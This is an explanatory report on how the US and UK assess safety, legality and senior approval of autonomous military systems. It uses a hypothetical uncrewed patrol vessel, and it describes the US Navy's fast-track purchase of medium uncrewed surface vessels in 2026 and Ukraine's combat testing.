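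NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a defence industry conference briefing from when the standard was new, explains that the category and the severity together set the level of engineering work, from 1 (the most) to 5 (the least). At level 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and they test the safety functions in depth. They may skip the code analysis at level 2, and the design analysis as well at level 3. Level 4 requires only safety tests, and level 5 requires no special safety work. Software needs less work if the accidents it could cause are less severe. Autonomous software that could cause only a marginal accident, for example, needs level 3.

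The safety standard and Directive 3000.09 use "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. The directive doesn't cover an unarmed vessel, but the vessel's steering software can still count as autonomous under the standard. A fire-and-forget missile is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive because an operator chose its target, but its guidance software may count as autonomous under the standard because nobody can correct it after launch.

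The category also depends on how people use the software. Suppose an officer must confirm each turn but does so every time without looking outside. The software is then steering the ship in practice, even though the safety file still places it in a less demanding category.

### The patrol vessel and the fishing boat

Suppose the hypothetical patrol vessel fails to give way at night and runs down a fishing boat. Someone could die, so the accident is catastrophic. If everyone survived but the patrol vessel sank, the accident would still be catastrophic, because a vessel like the $35.5 million Seahawk costs more than the $10 million threshold.

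If the two vessels detect each other at four nautical miles and close at 20 knots, a remote operator has up to twelve minutes to step in. If the fishing boat first shows up on radar at half a mile, the operator has 90 seconds. If the radio link is down, the operator can't step in at all. Engineers would probably class the navigation software as autonomous. Calling it semi-autonomous would save them no work, since both categories require level 1 for a catastrophic accident.

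As an invented example, suppose the vessel will have 2,000 close encounters during its life, the software will fail to give way in 1 out of 1,000, and the other crew will avoid a collision in nine out of ten of those failures. The expected number of collisions is then 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. At that probability, the accident is classed as frequent and the risk as High.

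Under the standard, engineers should eliminate the hazard if they can. If they can't, their options, in order of preference, are to change the design, add safety devices, add warnings and, only as a last resort, rely on procedures and training. Here they add a separate computer that stops the engines when the radar shows an obstacle dead ahead, and assume it fails one time in 100 when needed. This lowers the chance of a collision over the vessel's life to about 1 in 500, which is still "occasional", so the risk is still High.

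The fleet then agrees to keep the vessel out of the main fishing grounds, which reduces its close encounters from 2,000 to 500. The chance of a collision falls to about 1 in 2,000, which counts as "remote", and the risk drops to Serious. The programme executive officer can now sign in place of the assistant secretary, if the user representative agrees.

That last reduction depends on a procedure, the kind of safeguard engineers are supposed to trust least. If a later commander sends the vessel into the fishing grounds, the risk goes back to High, even though the software is the same. The programme manager could hardly ever sign for this hazard alone, because a possible death counts as a Medium risk only if its chance is below 1 in a million over the vessel's life, or about 1 in 500 million for each of the 500 encounters.

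The user representative in this case speaks for the fleet that wants the vessel within six months. Because the patrol vessel has no crew, the fishermen face most of the danger, but they have no representative.

### Where the method strains

Supporting the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that the example began with would take about 20 months of failure-free trials at five encounters a day. If testers gave no credit to the safeguards or the other crew, they would need about six million failure-free encounters to show directly that the chance of a collision over 2,000 encounters was below 1 in 1,000. That would take more than 3,000 years at the same pace.

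Engineers get around this by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, but the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The emergency stop might use the same radar as the navigation software, and heavy rain could blind both. If the stop fails in half of the cases where the navigation software has already failed, rather than in 1 out of 100, the chance of a collision over 500 encounters is about 2.5%, which makes the risk High again. Giving the emergency stop a thermal camera would make independence easier to defend than giving it a second computer that reads the same radar.

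Level 1 requires engineers to analyse the code. This works for the navigation software's fixed rules but reveals little about a learned system, whose behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers. A team could finish the analysis and still not know which boats the system will miss. If a programme leaves out required level 1 work, the standard treats the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or ask the acquisition executive to accept a High risk.

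One option is to give learned software less control. The patrol vessel's recogniser could report contacts to the destroyer, where a sailor checks each one against the camera picture and radar track before anyone acts on it. This may make the system safer, but programme managers in a hurry also have an incentive to claim that sailors will catch the recogniser's mistakes, because that claim reduces the required engineering work. Only the operational test with an ordinary crew can show whether sailors actually catch them.

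So the official who signs for learned software often chooses between several rows of the table with little evidence to tell them apart. The process still has some value because it records the assumptions under a named person. If the emergency stop turns out to fail far more often than 1 time in 100, investigators can see who relied on that figure and where it came from.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

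The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires separate reviews for weapons that select their own targets. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

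Formal development starts fairly late. In a major programme it begins at "Milestone B", when work moves from maturing the technology to engineering the product, and in smaller programmes it begins after a preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build and test early prototypes before the first senior review, as long as nobody uses them in operations.

Before development, the three officials must be satisfied that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They must also check that the planned tests are strict enough given the harm an unintended attack could cause.

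Before a weapon is fielded, the officials check that testers have assessed it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. They also check that somebody is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way units use the weapon that could make it fail. The directive sets no numerical limit for failures. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so the decision again depends on the judgement of the officials who sign.

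Both reviews also cover the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but expert help with those principles is scarce. The division that helps manage training on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, KJZZ reported from GAO's October audit. Four of the ten project officials in that audit said their requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI guidelines. The audit covered several kinds of AI projects, so it does not show how many weapons heading for senior review have this problem.

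A working group prepares the reviews. Its members come from the offices of the approving officials, the Joint Staff, the general counsel, the Pentagon's AI office and its shrunken operational test office. A programme manager who isn't sure whether a weapon needs the review can have the service ask the group.

### Which weapons are exempt

Many weapons with autonomous functions never reach the three officials. The directive exempts:

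- Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a fixed installation with people in it, or a crewed platform, against urgent or saturation attacks. They may select and engage only materiel, meaning equipment and supplies.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. These too may engage only materiel.
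- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's radio.

A saturation attack uses more missiles or drones at once than the defenders can handle one by one. The exemption for crewed platforms therefore covers situations where autonomy is most useful and the targets normally have no people in them. An exempt programme still has to go through testing, a legal review and the safety process. The directive also requires it to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

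If the patrol vessel later carries anti-ship missiles, it needs no senior review as long as an operator on the destroyer selects every target and the vessel has no autonomous mode. If the software may choose which ships to attack, the vessel needs both reviews. A gun that shoots down drones attacking the vessel could qualify for the third exemption as long as operators can supervise it. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies when jamming cuts the link, because a weapon is operator-supervised only if operators can end an engagement, and they cannot do so without the link.

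An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This rule is hard to apply to learned software. If the supplier retrains a recogniser four times a year, each new version may behave almost like the last, but the fourth may behave quite differently from the one officials approved. The directive does not define how large a change has to be to require new reviews.

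### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", any official involved in the reviews can request a waiver from the deputy secretary of defense. The directive does not define the phrase, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to announce it. In the running example, a commander who wants armed vessels at sea within six months could ask one of the under secretaries to request a waiver.

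The waiver removes only the requirements for the senior review, including the list of things the officials must verify. The directive's separate rules on testing, operator training and legal review still apply. A waived weapon should therefore be tested before it arrives, but three senior officials from different parts of the Pentagon no longer have to agree that the tests were good enough.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security concerns about such weapons, though it acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having rules for them. Its broader criticism applies readily to the waiver, because the need to hurry is greatest in a war, when a badly tested weapon could also do the most harm. Officials who face an unexpected threat, however, may judge that troops will die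 during a review. A waiver that expired after, say, six months would meet much of their need for speed, but the directive sets no such limit.

The department defended the 2023 version of the directive as a way to keep the United States ahead in both safety and fielding new systems, according to an Arms Control Association report. The association itself thought the clearer procedure was meant to make it easier to advance autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", Breaking Defense reported. He said the timing was due to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

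### What the public knows about the review

The public knows very little about how the senior review has worked. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still silent about the reviews nine months after the update. The following month, Bajak reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023) that a Pentagon drive to field large numbers of inexpensive drones might lead to earlier decisions on lethal autonomous weapons.

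The review process seems to have been obscure even inside the Pentagon before 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the work on the original 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that it wasn't clear how to start a review or whom to talk to. He thought the new version supplied the missing procedures.

The silence could mean that officials approve most weapons, that they reject some, or that they see hardly any because programmes design their weapons to qualify for an exemption. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so legislators may know more than the public does.

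A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The defence secretary, who can change a directive without a vote, would then need Congress to repeal those rules. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. But it leaves the required human judgement largely undefined.

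### The revision that has not appeared

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The 90-day deadline for the update fell on 3 September 2026. The revised directive had not come out by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and there was no sign of a published text by early December. The 2023 version is therefore still the latest public version.

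Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the update's stated purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That leaves open whether the senior review, its exemptions and the waiver will survive. A yearly review could also unsettle programmes. If a weapon takes three years to develop, the rules could change several times between approval to develop it and approval to field it.

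In a letter about the memorandum, Senator Gallego asked six questions (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both from weapons and from AI that only recommends targets. Such software can contribute to an attack on the wrong people even if it isn't a weapon covered by the directive.

Ruben Gallego also raised the less familiar danger that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or local civilians, hoping the host country would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this possibility and how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation. His remaining questions were about safeguards for local civilians, briefings for allies, and whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

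Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, more than two months before the revision was due, so a reply by then could only have described the Pentagon's intentions. His first question was about the content of the new directive, and without a published text nobody outside the government can check how the Pentagon has dealt with that question.

### Legal reviews

A lawyer must also examine each new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The United Kingdom, Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974.

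In the US review, lawyers mainly check whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that users cannot direct it at a military target. They judge the weapon as it is meant to be used. A favourable review doesn't make every later attack lawful, because the commander still has to decide whether a particular target is military and how much civilian harm to expect.

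Directive 3000.09 requires the services to obtain a legal review when they intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, even one exempt from senior review. For weapons that go to the three officials, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding, in coordination with the department's general counsel. For counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon wants lawyers to finish the review within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

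Lawyers reviewing a rifle can mostly rely on its design and ammunition, but they need test results for a weapon with a learned recogniser, because whether its users can direct it at a military target depends partly on error rates. Suppose the patrol vessel's recogniser is right in only a little over a third of its warship alarms, as in the earlier example with ten warships among every 1,000 contacts. The system may well pass if a sailor checks each alarm, but it is hard to see how the lawyers could approve launching a missile automatically after each one. The lawyers would also have to know how common warships are in the waters where the fleet plans to use the system.

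Retraining a model may change its error rates without changing anything a lawyer would recognise as the weapon's design. The rule on modifications gives lawyers a reason to review the weapon again, but somebody has to tell them that the retrained model counts as a modification.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and negotiators in Geneva have so far produced only non-binding text. In September 2026 the United States and Russia got negotiators to drop a proposed requirement that people review targets identified by AI, along with references to explainability and traceability, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. The text still describes human control and judgement as necessary to comply with international law. The Pentagon's 2023 directive is stricter on one of these points because it requires technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit.

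### The British duty holders

In Britain, named commanders called duty holders are personally responsible for the safety of the activities they run. The role was created after a Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An independent review in 2009 blamed a poor safety case and unclear responsibilities, among other failings. The Ministry of Defence then introduced duty holders, first in military aviation and later for other activities with a serious risk to life.

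There are usually three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder, for example the commander of an air station, runs the activity day to day. The operating duty holder, usually a more senior officer, oversees several such units, and the senior duty holder is typically the head of the service. Each must make sure that risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), or else refer the matter upwards or stop the activity.

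Under ALARP, a tolerable risk may still be too high. Suppose a thermal camera for the patrol vessel costs £50,000 and would prevent half of the remaining collisions. A British duty holder would need a good reason to leave it out, such as a cost or delay grossly out of proportion to the benefit. American engineers also have to reduce risks, but MIL-STD-882E expressly lets them work within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. With only six months available, an American programme manager could more easily argue that the camera must wait.

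According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*, a project official with formally delegated safety responsibilities authorises the safety case report, which presents the argument and evidence that a system is safe. Before that, the project team decides whether it can accept the risks, and it may have to go back and reduce any it cannot accept. The duty holder then relies on the safety case when deciding how to operate the equipment.

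The British system differs from the American one mainly in who is accountable while the equipment is in use. A US programme executive officer who accepts a Serious risk usually has no part in running the patrols. A British duty holder commands the people who run them, and can restrict or stop the activity. That gives duty holders a strong reason to notice when the vessel drifts into the fishing grounds. It may also make them more cautious than a fleet commander would like, since they answer personally for a death.

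The rules for AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the ministry published in November 2024. It covers AI systems from planning to use and requires teams to assess their ethical and technical risks. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee how their parts of the ministry apply the rules, but they do not replace the duty holders. For a British version of the patrol vessel, the ministry would therefore have to decide both whether the AI is dependable and whether the voyages are safe enough. A duty holder deciding whether the voyages are safe enough would face the same shortage of evidence as the American official.

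## How is AI bought for platforms when time is short?

The hypothetical fleet commander wants a patrol vessel in six months, which is faster than any ordinary American programme could supply one. Buyers in a hurry can skip or postpone some steps, or make a company do the work at its own expense before the government orders anything. Each option affects how much anyone knows about the software when it first goes to sea.

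### The ordinary sequence and four faster routes

In an ordinary programme, a service defines its need, compares ways of meeting it and pays companies to mature the technology. It then picks a design, funds its development and builds a small first batch for the operational testers. Federal law bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until the initial operational test is complete, so the service should find serious faults while it owns few copies. But major programmes routinely take a decade, as Richards (2026) points out in *Prototype Warfare*, and commercial autonomy software changes far faster.

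A prototype agreement, legally called an "other transaction", is largely exempt from the main federal contracting rules and most procurement statutes, according to National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* (2026). The service must still use competitive procedures as far as practicable. If the prototype succeeds, the company can then receive a production order, sometimes without another competition.

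The software pathway, which the Pentagon set up in 2020, replaces one large delivery with many small ones. A programme should get a first usable version to its operators within about a year and then release updates at least annually. Engineers automate many of the tests and repeat them for each release. The navy could buy the patrol vessel's target-recognition software this way and its hull by another route, but sailors would then be using early versions of the software while testers were still learning about them.

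Urgent-need procedures start when a commander reports a gap that threatens lives or a mission. The Pentagon aims to fill it within two years and often within months. Testers check safety and basic performance first, then run fuller tests while troops use the equipment. The best-known American case is the purchase of mine-resistant trucks, which did not involve AI. The Pentagon made the trucks its top purchasing priority in 2007 because roadside bombs were killing soldiers in Iraq. It ordered existing designs from several companies at once and kept testing them during production.

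Leasing suits a fleet commander who needs a vessel quickly, because the vessel already exists. The supplier still owns the vessel and usually maintains it, and its employees may also operate it. Saildrone, an American manufacturer, says its contractor-owned and contractor-operated vessels have covered about 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012 (Military Times, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy*, 2026).

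| Route | What gets shorter | What often moves later | What the supplier takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement | Contract procedure, later competition | Operational testing | Sometimes the cost of development |
| Software pathway | Approval of detailed requirements | Testing of later features | Frequent tests and releases |
| Urgent need | Approval of the need, first round of tests | Full operational test, long-term training and repair plans | Fast production of an existing design |
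| Lease | Development and delivery | The decision whether to own the system | Maintenance, updates and sometimes operation |

These routes leave less time to gather the evidence needed for the safety decision, the legal review and the senior review of autonomous weapons, but none of them by itself removes those steps.

### The US Navy's vessel marketplace

The US Navy's marketplace for medium uncrewed surface vessels is the largest current test of fast buying. It replaced the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme, which the Navy announced in July 2025 and cancelled about eight months later. That programme sought vessels that could carry containers comparable in weight to the Mark 70 missile launcher. Military Times reported that Rebecca Gassler, who then ran the Navy's work on robotic and autonomous systems, said the old programme served one mission while the new one covered a wider range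 of missions. One company, Blue Water Autonomy, had already invested in building a vessel for the cancelled programme.

The Navy opened the marketplace on 26 March 2026 and took proposals until 17 April. It wanted a vessel that could carry up to 25 tonnes for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in sea state 4, with waves of up to about eight feet. The vessel also had to hold at least two 40-foot shipping containers, so the Navy could change its sensors or weapons without redesigning the ship. Jamison (2026) writes in *Navy Advances 7 Medium USV Concepts to Prototype Evaluation Phase* that the arrangement shifts the risk of research and development to industry. In the solicitation, the Navy wrote that it was "no longer interested in paying industry to build prototypes" (quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Turn The Lights Back On*, 2026).

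Twenty-five companies submitted proposals. Officials marked them pass or fail on the vessel's design, the company's readiness to manufacture it and its plan for a test on the water. On 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) announced that designs from seven companies had passed: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII). Any company whose vessel completed the trial would receive $15 million and become eligible for a production order, while a company that failed would bear its own costs.

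The summer trials tested how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, whether it could navigate by itself under the collision regulations, and whether it could complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. On the long mission, a vessel had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles with a single input from its control station, according to Christopher Miller, the acting head of the Navy's robotics portfolio, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. PortNews' *US shipbuilder HII wins Navy order for 10 ROMULUS unmanned vessels* cites HII as saying that the Navy monitored its team for 13 days, including an autonomous run of 420 nautical miles in 28 hours.

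On 29 September the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Galliano, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel. Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Contracts To Three MUSV Phase One Trials Winners* reported that the Navy had weighed the vessels' autonomy along with their design, production schedule and cost. Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines won no order but each received the $15 million. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026) listed Birdon among the companies that completed the trials, but The Vanguard USA, drawing on USNI News, reported that Birdon had not met the requirements. The second account fits better with the payments, since Birdon did not receive $15 million.

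The Navy took six months to go from solicitation to orders, and it expects the first vessels by the end of September 2027, about 18 months after the solicitation. Seahawk took 40 months from order to delivery. This comparison slightly overstates the marketplace's speed because some companies had started earlier. HII says it began securing suppliers and production capacity in 2025, before the Navy opened the marketplace. Even on this schedule, the hypothetical commander's six months would run out by the time the shipyard received its order.

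Phase two opened in September, and proposals will be accepted for five years. Testing is due to start as early as 16 November. This phase drops the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea. Miller told reporters he was easing the harder requirements to keep a "healthy competitive industrial base", Military Times reported. He had taken over in August, when the Navy fired Gassler after eight months in the job.

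### What a day at sea proves

A successful long run is good evidence that an engine, a rudder and a generator can work for a day with nobody aboard to fix them. It is weaker evidence that the vessel can do what the Navy asked for, which was to cover 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots. That would take 100 hours. HII's run lasted 28 hours at an average of 15 knots, so it covered only about a sixth of the required distance. The Navy may have tested top speed separately.

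The trial vessel may also differ from the one the shipyard will build. Military Times reported that the chosen companies were to prepare for a test with a surrogate vessel. After such a test, engineers still have to show that the software's assumptions about turning and stopping hold for the new ship.

The trial provides less evidence about the autonomy. If HII's software had no failures in 28 hours, testers could be 95% confident only that it fails no more than about once every nine hours on average. If it had run continuously without failure for all 13 days, which HII does not claim, the limit would be about one failure every 104 hours, which would still allow more than 40 failures on a six-month patrol.

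For collision avoidance, the number of encounters matters more than the hours of testing. Even if a vessel handled all ten of its encounters with other vessels correctly, the software could still mishandle up to 26% of such encounters. A faster vessel also has less time to react. At the required 25 knots, it would have less than eight minutes to avoid a fishing boat approaching at six knots from four nautical miles away.

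The "single input" rule tests whether the vessel can operate without help, but not whether an operator would notice a mistake and correct it in time, which is one of the safeguards a safety engineer might want to rely on. Companies also knew roughly what the trial involved. Passing brought $15 million and a chance at an order worth about $400 million, so they had a strong incentive to tune their software to that task.

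The capabilities the Navy listed for the trial do not include telling warships from merchant ships. The hypothetical patrol vessel might therefore arrive with a recogniser that has not been through a trial, even though its navigation software has. If the Navy later loads a container of missiles onto the vessel, the vessel becomes part of a weapon system, and decisions about that weapon will need evidence that nobody collected in the first trial.

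Richards argues that a long voyage shows an engineering capability, while repeated operations alongside destroyers and Marines show how commanders can use a vessel when communications get worse and whether the Navy asked for the right vessel. His argument supports giving sailors a few vessels early more strongly than it supports ordering 30 before sailors have used them.

### Saildrone's exclusion goes to court

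Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy were among the 18 companies that failed the first stage, and both sued. The government replied that the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts, had no jurisdiction over a competition for prototype agreements. Judge Philip Hadji rejected that argument on 29 October 2026. He treated the competition as a step in buying ships because the Navy had identified a need, held a $2.1 billion appropriation and offered production orders only to companies that succeeded with their prototypes. Another judge on the same court had taken a narrower view in 2025, and no higher court has settled the question, according to Fox Rothschild.

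A day later the judge ruled that the Navy had treated Saildrone unfairly. Officials had eliminated its design because a summary sheet listed loaded displacements (the weight of water a loaded vessel pushes aside) above the stated maximum, but they had let Sea Machines through with a similar discrepancy. The Navy has 60 days to reevaluate Saildrone by the same standard, and until it does, it may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion to production, according to The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* (2026), which drew on Breaking Defense and The Maritime Executive. The 30 vessels already ordered cost about $1.2 billion, so the Navy could order about seven more before then.

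Blue Water lost its case. It had planned to test a catamaran, but the vessel it meant to produce had a single hull with a narrow, upright bow. The judge accepted the Navy's view that the catamaran did not represent that vessel.

Neither dispute concerned the quality of a company's autonomy software. Officials made the first cut from written submissions, so a mismatch on a form could eliminate a vessel that might have done well at sea. A fast competition leaves little time to ask the company about such mismatches. If other judges follow the ruling, losing bidders will be able to challenge these competitions, which would add a check on fairness and probably some delay.

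### The PRIME interceptor

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran a smaller project called PRIME. The office wanted an inexpensive, production-ready boat that could cross hundreds of miles of contested water by itself, wait in an assigned area and then sprint to intercept a fleeing vessel. It received 116 proposals. HII delivered two boats in December 2025, and they went through company demonstrations, government-led tests of their autonomy, seakeeping trials and tests in degraded conditions.

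The unit then sent HII a memorandum confirming that the prototype had met its main technical goals and supporting a "potential transition to production", according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*, which relays HII's account. The memorandum made an order possible but was not itself an order. It also did not settle residual risk or release to the fleet, which other officials decide.

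PRIME tested a more demanding military task than the Navy's 26-hour run, because the boat had to deal with a vessel manoeuvring against it. But the public account does not give the number of attempts, failures or operator interventions. In practice, the projects differed mainly in what followed. The Navy went from its demonstration to 30 vessels within months, while PRIME produced a recommendation and two boats, which are much easier to change than 30.

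### Orders to move faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 called for an "AI-first warfighting force" (quoted in Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, 2026). It gave each major part of the department 30 days to name at least three projects that would quickly follow the strategy's leading ones. The Pentagon's AI office had to share the necessary data, models and infrastructure across the department, and computing power was to expand from data centres to remote and battlefield settings, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy explicitly treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding AI that behaves imperfectly.

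The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 followed in June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting rapid adoption first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. By 3 October, 120 days after signature, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to update their procurement processes to bring in such models quickly from several vendors. The memorandum also requires agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling or altering AI that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

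NSPM-11 still requires "rigorous security and functionality measures" and calls for standard test methods, also within 120 days. By that deadline, officials had to update the buying process but only had to submit the test methods for review. The memorandum's planned AI test range also depends on funding from Congress. Buying could therefore speed up before the new test methods are ready. Most of these procurement orders concern advanced general-purpose models, so they affect a planning agent at headquarters more than a patrol vessel's steering.

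The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 includes many provisions to speed the adoption of AI, but it also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses and guidelines for buying future ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth applied the same thinking to approvals in the counter-drone memorandum, which he signed on 28 September and the department announced on 2 October. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. Every approval step must have someone responsible for it, a deadline and a route for escalation. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against small drones. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the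 secretary's office.

When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant an interim, conditional or time-limited approval so troops can use the system while the longer paperwork continues. They must also reuse evidence that another service or federal agency has already accepted, ExecutiveGov reported. The goal is to approve tested systems for connection to military networks within days or weeks.

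The corrected copy of 5 November removes references to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's new drone office and tells the services to send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. It tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reported. The ten-day target for legal reviews does not help a programme that has yet to measure the error rates its lawyers need.

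Requiring written refusals corrects an imbalance, because an official who approved a dangerous system always left a signature on file, while one who delayed a request for months often left none. The new rule could also push officials towards approval, since a refusal now brings paperwork and attention from above. Whether it does will depend on how the secretary's office treats the first well-argued refusals.

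Reusing another service's tests saves months if the system and its surroundings are the same. Suppose the army has approved an anti-drone gun on a truck and the navy wants it on a patrol vessel. The army's results on ammunition and recognising drones remain useful, but they do not show how well the gun aims from a rolling deck, or whether its software mistakes a seabird near the waves for a drone.

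Deciding whether to delay a system for testing requires estimates of the risk of waiting and the risk of using it untested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone has a 2% chance of seriously damaging the patrol vessel in any month, and that the gun would halve it. Waiting three months for tests then adds about three percentage points of risk to the vessel. Suppose also that the tests have a one-in-four chance of finding a fault that would otherwise give the gun a 20% chance of hitting a friendly helicopter. The tests then remove five points of risk, and the helicopter has people in it while the vessel does not, so testing first is the better choice. On a crewed ship under attack every night, it would probably be better to install the gun at once. Before testing, however, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a hidden fault, whereas commanders see the drone attacks for themselves.

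The Pentagon has also reorganised its purchasing staff. In the summer of 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership and oversees all its drone and counter-drone spending. The Navy created a similar post for its robotic vessels in August, and a development centre is to work out tactics and training for them. Officials were also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had announced at the end of September. These offices give a few people more of the buying decisions, which should reduce delays. The people who approve a system may then also be judged on how many they deliver.

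### Ukraine's testing in combat

Ukraine has gone furthest in combining purchase, testing and use. Its defence ministry must normally approve a weapon and enter it in a catalogue before the state buys it centrally, but wartime rules have greatly shortened that process. Combat units also buy drones with their own budgets and receive many from charities. Brave1, which the government launched in 2023, gives developers grants and connects them with units that will try their products. Since 2025 it has invited foreign companies to send equipment for trials at the front.

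Many of these drones use AI only to follow a target through the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often breaks the radio link. The operator first flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen. Developers hear within days whether the software worked and can send out a new version soon afterwards. Russian units change their jamming and camouflage just as quickly, so a drone that took two years to approve might be useless by the time it arrived.

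In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could build four million drones a year and had already contracted for 1.5 million. These figures cover all drones, most of which had no AI guidance. Under another government scheme, units earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on new equipment, so the ministry learns what soldiers find useful.

Combat tests a system against a real enemy, which no exercise can do, but combat records have weaknesses as test evidence. Units earn points for filing videos of hits, while a drone that lost its target in a field may leave no record. Nobody can repeat the same attack with the old and new software to compare them. A pilot's improving skill may also make the software look better than it is.

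Ukraine's method suits a cheap drone that makes one flight. If a version fails, the unit loses a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and stops using that version. A $40 million vessel is meant to serve for many years and shares the sea with civilian traffic, and in peacetime there is no invasion to justify a high failure rate. The Navy could copy the quick exchange between users and developers without accepting the same losses.

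### Arguments for and against speed

The mine-resistant trucks are good evidence for buying quickly. A slower purchase would have left soldiers in more vulnerable vehicles for longer, and commanders credited the trucks with saving many lives. In Ukraine, where each side keeps developing countermeasures to the other's systems, a system that arrives late may be worth very little. According to Military Times, American auditors, who often criticise haste, reported in June 2026 that the Navy needed to rethink quickly how it invests in robotic systems. Slow programmes do not guarantee good tests either, because their operational tests often come when changes have become expensive.

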